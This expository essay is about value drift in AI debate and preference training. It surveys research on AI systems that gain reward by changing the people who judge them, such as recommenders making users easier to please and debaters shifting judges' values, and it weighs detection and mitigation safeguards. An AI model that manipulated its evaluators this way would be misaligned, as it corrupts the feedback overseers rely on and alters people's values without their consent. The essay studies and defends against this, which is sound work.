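A better training objective may not remove the need to decide which changes are improvements. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined eight objectives in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and found serious problems with all of them. Standard models of AI decisions use one fixed reward function, which scores each action by how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues instead wrote the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and allowed the AI's actions to change θ. The designer then has to decide which θ to use when adding up the rewards.

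| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI may gain by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Almost any influence is allowed if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may lock in the person's old values |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on this, and may still influence them badly |
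| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Harmful short-term influence can still pay |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

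In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but seeing it makes him want more, so the AI gains 100 points for each later one. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Under initial reward, the AI leaves him alone, but if he already believes in conspiracies at the start, the AI keeps him that way.

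Even scoring an AI by a person's initial values can give it a reason to change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial values encourages him to become one. He does and hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it because his earlier self wanted it.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious objective. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) The AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one to which no alternative is better by some of those values without being worse by others. In Bob's example, only doing nothing passes, because being shown conspiracy theories is worse than doing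 nothing by his original values. Those values would still rule out showing him conspiracy theories even after he became a conspiracy theorist.

In Grace and Hana's case, the rule would also block a recommendation to allow kidney payments. The values they shared in January favour payment, and so do Hana's December values, but Grace's December values oppose it by 0.06. A more manipulative debater could make this problem worse, because any set of values it could produce in a judge would be able to block a recommendation.

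Carroll and colleagues say that ordinary training on people's preferences is close to final reward, because people evaluate an answer after reading it. The same is true of debate, where the judge votes after hearing the arguments. A debater can therefore win by satisfying the values the judge had at the start or by changing them before she votes.

Carroll and colleagues give small, invented examples, but one clear example is enough to show that an objective can go wrong. The examples don't prove that every possible objective must fail. The researchers assumed that the AI knew exactly what people wanted and how that would change, so better knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose values are changing, even though they have no general theory of how to do it.

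### Why freezing values is also a choice

A developer who distrusts all these tests might record the judges' weights in January and use them to score every later debate. Debaters would then gain nothing by changing the judges' weights, but the scores would also ignore anything the judges learned after January. For example, an AI trained on the values Irish judges held about abortion in 1983 might still defend the country's ban.

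Tomašev and colleagues used simulations to study what happens when AI assistants rely on outdated values. Each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V, and regularly replaces M with

(1 − λ)M + λV,

where λ is how fast it learns. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards M. If λ is zero, M never changes, and the assistant keeps pulling people back to the values they started with. Even when λ is above zero, a strong pull can slow people's adaptation to a changing society.

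But the model assumes that each social environment has a best set of values, so people who fail to adapt are worse off by definition. The simulations show how values could freeze, but not whether the values people would otherwise have adopted are morally better.

Freezing someone's values is easier to defend when they ask for it. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster used the story in an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), to discuss people who sensibly bind their future selves. A judge might ask a developer to ignore any later change in her views on cruelty. But she would be using her present values to decide which future changes to resist, and those values might be mistaken.

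*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate value change without preventing legitimate change. A developer who freezes judges' values to avoid illegitimate change may also prevent legitimate change. If the developer kept Grace and Hana at their January weights, both would score kidney sales +0.3 and vote yes. They would agree only because the developer had decided that nothing they learned from the debates about how much freedom or exploitation matters should affect their verdicts.

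## How could changed judges feed back into training, and what would limit it?

A developer who doesn't freeze the judges' values has to keep collecting verdicts from people whose values may be changing. The verdicts train the debaters for the next batch of debates, and those debates may change how much weight the judges give to different values. Any change then affects the verdicts used to reward the debaters in the next round of training.

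Developers already face a simpler version of this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", a change in people's labels over time, among the common errors in preference data, and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that when raters' preferences shift, the reward learned from them can reflect the shift. With debate, the system trained on the ratings may itself cause the shift. If a second model learns to predict the judges' verdicts, their new values also affect debates that no person reads.

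### Influence with and without an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the shift that occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

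The data can change because the judges' values change or because different people take part. Suppose a panel starts with 50 judges like Ana and 50 like Ben. If five judges like Ana and 20 like Ben quit, 60% of the remaining judges will be like Ana, although nobody's values have changed. A developer who surveyed only the remaining judges would find no change in their values, even though the rewards had changed.

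A debater has an incentive to change judges if changing them would raise its score. Training may still not teach it to do so, for example because the benefit comes too late to count toward its reward. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. A debater can also change judges by accident, without any incentive, so removing incentives wouldn't prevent this. If it mentions freedom in every speech because its training text often did, judges may come to care more about freedom even though mentioning it never won the debater a debate.

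Hidden incentives can also reappear. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round but raised it by a full point in the next. Training counted only the current round, so the agents should have defected, and with a basic learning method they did. But when an outer process kept replacing the worst-scoring agents with copies of the best-scoring ones, the agents often learned to cooperate, partly because those that had recently cooperated were receiving the extra point when the process compared scores. Agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, mostly cooperated in three of five runs even without this replacement.

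A developer could create a similar outer process without meaning to. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a debater, each with its own panel, and keeps the version whose panel agrees most often. A version that had made its judges think alike would look best. The developer's choice would then reward that version for changing its judges, even though no single debate had done so.

### Does the zero-sum game prevent drift?

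Debate seems well protected against deliberate attempts to change judges. The opponent argues for the other side, debaters are rewarded only for the current debate, and copies of one network that swap sides gain nothing overall from a change in a judge's leanings.

This protection is weaker when the roles are fixed. If one network always proposes answers and another always criticises them, the proposer would gain if judges grew tired of criticism. A reward that ends with each debate should keep the proposer from learning to act on that incentive, but tests by Krueger and colleagues suggest it may not always do so.

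Short-term rewards can also leave long-term harm unpenalized. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that optimizes only for the next click. It shows clickbait because users' later disappointment doesn't count against it. Similarly, a debater could win with an appeal that makes judges more cynical about moral argument, without being penalized for that effect.

The zero-sum argument has a bigger gap, which the scoring model helps to explain. Raising a judge's weight on one consideration by δ changes her score by

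δ × s,

where s is the net strength of the arguments about that consideration. Suppose one debater argues that adults should be free to sell a kidney (+2), and the other replies that people in debt aren't really free to refuse (−2). The net strength of liberty is then zero. Both debaters have talked about freedom at length, and the judge's weight on liberty may have risen by 0.3, but her score on kidney sales hasn't changed. Neither debater would have gained by telling her that freedom matters less than they both implied.

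In the next debate, on whether cyclists must wear helmets, the only argument about liberty might count +2 against the law. The extra weight moves the score by 0.6, which could decide a close verdict. The side this hurts can argue that safety matters more, but earlier debates have already changed the judge it has to persuade.

Competition does correct some omissions. If both debaters have ignored the sale of the body and Ben is judging, the opponent of payment can win him over by mentioning it. This works only if the debater thinks of the argument and the argument favours its side. Debaters have no such incentive to challenge a framing of the question that affects both sides equally.

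Rahman, Sadek and Desai found a common shift across three companies' models, which suggests that models may well share such framings. Developers shouldn't expect debaters to have opposite leanings just because they argue for opposite answers.

### A model of the drift

A simple calculation shows how small changes could build up. Call each batch of debates between two updates of the debaters a round. Suppose each round closes 3% of the remaining gap between the judges' values and the debaters' shared leaning. After t rounds, the share of the original gap that has closed is

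1 − 0.97ᵗ.

After 50 rounds this is 78%.

Now suppose that after each round the developer replaces 10% of the judges, chosen at random, with fresh ones who have the original values. If x is the average share of the gap closed, one more round gives

x′ = 0.9 × (x + 0.03(1 − x)) = 0.873x + 0.027.

The movement stops when x′ equals x, so x = 0.027 / 0.127, or about 21%. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements.

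The result depends on where the new judges come from. If the public uses the same AI, new judges' values may already have shifted. The last column shows the case where they have shifted half as far as the current panel's.

| Rounds | No replacement | 10% replaced, original values | 10% replaced, values already shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 20 | 46% | 20% | 28% |
| 50 | 78% | 21% | 34% |
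| Eventually | 100% | 21% | 35% |

If the public moved as fast as the panel, replacement would only delay the drift, and the whole gap would eventually close.

If judges move 21% of the way on average, some may still move much further. Suppose everyone starts with Ben's weights and the debaters lean towards Ana's. A judge who has moved 21% of the way would still clearly oppose kidney sales, with a score of about −1.0. But anyone who serves for 19 rounds moves far enough to vote yes. With random replacement, about one judge in seven would eventually have served that long.

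Forgetting limits the movement in judges' values much as replacing judges does. If judges stay on the panel but lose half of their accumulated shift between rounds, the movement levels off at about 3%. Existing experiments don't establish how fast such shifts fade.

The calculation also keeps the debaters' leaning fixed. If training moves the debaters a share λ of the way towards the judges each round, while the judges move a share c towards the debaters, the two meet partway. The judges cover

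c / (c + λ)

of the distance. With c at 3% and λ at 27%, they cover only a tenth of it. But verdicts can train a leaning out of the debaters only if it costs them votes. For a framing that both debaters share, λ could be close to zero, and then the judges do nearly all the moving.

If the judges' values and the debaters' arguments come to match, further retraining changes nothing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes repeated training on human preferences as a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. A reward model is stable if training an AI against it and then collecting new data would produce the same reward model. Repeated training is guaranteed to reach a stable point quickly only under certain conditions, one of which is that the data don't change too much with each update. Even if training does settle, the judges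 and debaters might have ended up with the same bias. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that retraining on a person's latest preferences may not help once an AI has changed those preferences, because the person may ask for more of the same.

### Evidence for feedback loops

An experiment on recognising emotions tested part of a loop like this. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants then judged faces, saw the classifier's answer and could revise their own. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, rose from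 about 50% to 61% by the last block of trials.

When people saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, their bias didn't grow. The classifier seems to have exaggerated the bias because its training answers were noisy. It reproduced a 3-point bias when that bias was added to correct training answers, but classified every group of faces as sad when the same bias was added to random ones.

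This matters for any model that predicts judges' verdicts. If judges split 53 to 47 on a kind of moral question for no reason the model can detect, a model that must pick one winner may pick the same side every time. Having the model output probabilities should reduce the problem, since it could then output 53%. The experiment tested judgments of faces, so it doesn't show that values would change the same way. It also covered only one pass through the loop, since Glickman and Sharot didn't train another classifier on the second group's answers.

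*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if the loop continued. In the model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own noisy measurements and consults the AI, which learns from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident, and the AI then learns from their more confident beliefs.

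Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as oneself. The group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough. In numerical simulations, the group's belief approached the truth when the left-hand side was 0.9, but settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

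Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, but whether it is depends on how trust changes with group size. If the AI gave each person so little weight that all of them together counted as one person, people would have to trust the AI more than themselves for lock-in to occur. Contested moral questions also have no agreed quantity to estimate, but the double counting could still happen. For example, Ana may feel that a debate confirms her view of liberty when the debaters learned that view from her own verdicts.

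*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a different model, with one variable each for human thinking, data quality and AI capability. In its simulation, too, greater reliance on AI could push the system into a state with little diversity. Such a loop is possible under each model's assumptions, but neither model gives an estimate of how likely it is.

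Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on topics such as population decline. Each copy consulted an "authority", another copy that could read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and simulated groups often differ from real ones.

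The third part of Qiu and colleagues' study used 837,989 real conversations from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

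Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks. The variety of topics in someone's messages is a poor measure of what they believe. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a model that learns from their conversations or one that doesn't, and then measure their values directly.

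### A loop can also hold values still

In the drift model, debaters pull judges towards something new. The assistants that Tomašev and colleagues simulated pose nearly the opposite danger, because they pull people back towards values they used to hold. The size of the delay depends on how fast users learn from their surroundings (w), how strongly the AI pulls (α) and how fast it updates its picture of them (λ). When the best values for the surroundings move at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by

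(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

Without the AI, the lag would be v / w. At the default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the AI doubles the lag. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is six times v / w.

By contrast, the gap between the user and the AI is v / λ, however strong the pull is. A developer who checked only how closely debaters matched their judges therefore couldn't tell whether the debaters were holding the judges back a little or a lot. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which people keep using an AI because it agrees with them while both fall behind. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape, because people would be less likely to notice that the AI's picture of them was out of date.

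The effect is larger if society's norms also respond to people's values. In the model, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from their surroundings, norms move at half the speed of the outside changes behind them. An AI with the default settings reduces that fraction to a third.

In another version, developers give the AI fixed values of their own. These values draw the whole population together and make subcultures less distinct, even when people have little influence on one another. A leaning that all debaters share would have a similar effect.

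Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the AI's influence whenever users fall behind and updating the AI faster. In their simulations, this helps people adapt after a sudden change. But it requires measuring how far people are from the best values for their circumstances, which nobody can do when the question is about kidney sales. Faster updates also have a drawback in the debate loop, because the debaters would learn sooner from judges they had just changed.

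### Detecting drift

A developer could use several safeguards against drift, some to detect it and others to limit it.

| Safeguard | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison judges | Detects differences that grow with exposure to debates | They have less practice |
| Judging old debates again | Detects new verdicts on an unchanged text | Ordinary inconsistency can look like drift |
| Value surveys | Detect changes in value weights | The questions may affect the answers |
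| Random rotation | Limits the panel's average drift | Loss of experienced judges |
| Exposure limits | Limit how far any one judge can drift | Loss of the most experienced judges |
| Penalties on induced shifts | Train debaters to change judges less | May freeze judges' values |

The best evidence of whether debates change judges would come from comparing experienced judges with judges who have seen few or no debates. The developer should recruit all the judges together, assign them to the two groups at random and later show everyone the same transcripts. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support would take roughly 390 independent verdicts from each group, so small panels would miss moderate drift. Some of the transcripts should have known answers. If the experienced judges are more accurate on those, part of their disagreement with the comparison group may come from skill rather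 than changed values.

Both groups also need the same screen layout and instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that interface design and training can change the preferences people express even when the underlying reward stays fixed. A redesigned voting page could therefore change how judges vote, and this could be mistaken for a change in their values.

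Judging old debates again takes less work, because the developer already has the transcripts and the first verdicts. Suppose judges change their votes on 30 of 200 old debates. Ordinary inconsistency would be enough to explain 16 changes in favour of liberty and 14 against it, but chance is unlikely to explain a split of 25 to five.

Even a lopsided result wouldn't prove that the debates caused it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of preference data and found that people's inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority view on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The developer should therefore also show the old debates again to people who judged them once and have seen no others since. Judges may also remember their earlier votes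 and repeat them, which would hide real drift.

Value surveys come closest to measuring drift in judges' values, especially if they include choices with the facts stated. But Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite research in which merely asking people about their values changed those values. One way to check for this is to survey some judges only at the end and compare their answers with those of judges surveyed twice. A survey given straight after a debate can also make a passing change look lasting. Judges' opinions of the debaters can't replace these surveys, because in Rahman, Sadek and Desai's experiment, people's ratings of the models did not predict whose priorities changed.

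### Limiting drift

Rotating judges reduces drift without anyone having to detect it, but it also removes experienced judges. If judges need five rounds to become skilled and the developer replaces a random 10% of them after each round, about 41% of the panel will always lack that experience.

Fixed terms would limit drift better than random replacement. If every judge leaves after ten rounds and the start dates are evenly spread, the developer still replaces 10% of the panel each round. At the assumed rate of 3%, the average drift falls from 21% to about 12%, and no judge moves more than 26%. Retiring judges could work on factual debates, where the developer can check their accuracy and changes in their values matter less.

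The debaters could rotate too. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of an environment, so that a learner that changed one copy would not be there to benefit. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most of their test games but worked poorly in their simulated news recommender. In debate, moving debaters between panels might weaken an incentive to change judges, but it wouldn't prevent accidental drift. If all the debaters share a leaning, they would push every panel the same way.

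A more direct method is to penalise an AI for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would affect their preferences. They compared the predicted changes with two kinds of "safe shift", one in which preferences stay as they were at the start and one in which they develop as they would if the recommender showed items at random. The penalised recommender had to choose items that would also appeal to users with those safe preferences.

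They tested this on simulated users. Without a penalty, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement when measured by users' current preferences, but −0.08 when measured by their starting preferences. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. Engagement by current preferences fell by about 30%, a larger drop than the "slight expense" the paper describes. The model that predicted preferences underestimated the harm, giving the unpenalised recommender 1.28 instead of −0.08 by users' starting preferences, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

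Applying the method to debate would be difficult. The simulated users' preferences varied along a single dimension, and the researchers designed the users so that a system would benefit from manipulating them. A developer would also need a baseline for how judges' values would have changed anyway, preferably from judges who read debates between people or no debates at all. Randomly chosen debates wouldn't provide that baseline if the same debaters wrote all of them.

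The larger problem is that a penalty for shifting judges' values would apply to good arguments as well as manipulation. If testimony from kidney sellers leads judges to care more about exploitation, a debater would lose points for presenting it. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing an AI's incentive to change people's preferences over giving it an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's minds. Carroll and colleagues also say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. For moral debates, using estimated shifts as a warning for people to investigate would be safer than subtracting them from the debaters' rewards.

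Suppose such a warning shows that experienced judges support kidney sales 10 percentage points more often than the comparison group. The developer could stop using verdicts on that question as rewards while people investigate the cause. It could then show the comparison judges the arguments that seem to have changed the experienced judges' views, along with the best objections from people who took no part in the debates. If the comparison judges' views move the same way, the arguments probably caused the change, though they may not justify it. Because the comparison judges will now have seen these arguments, the developer would need to keep other judges in reserve who haven't.
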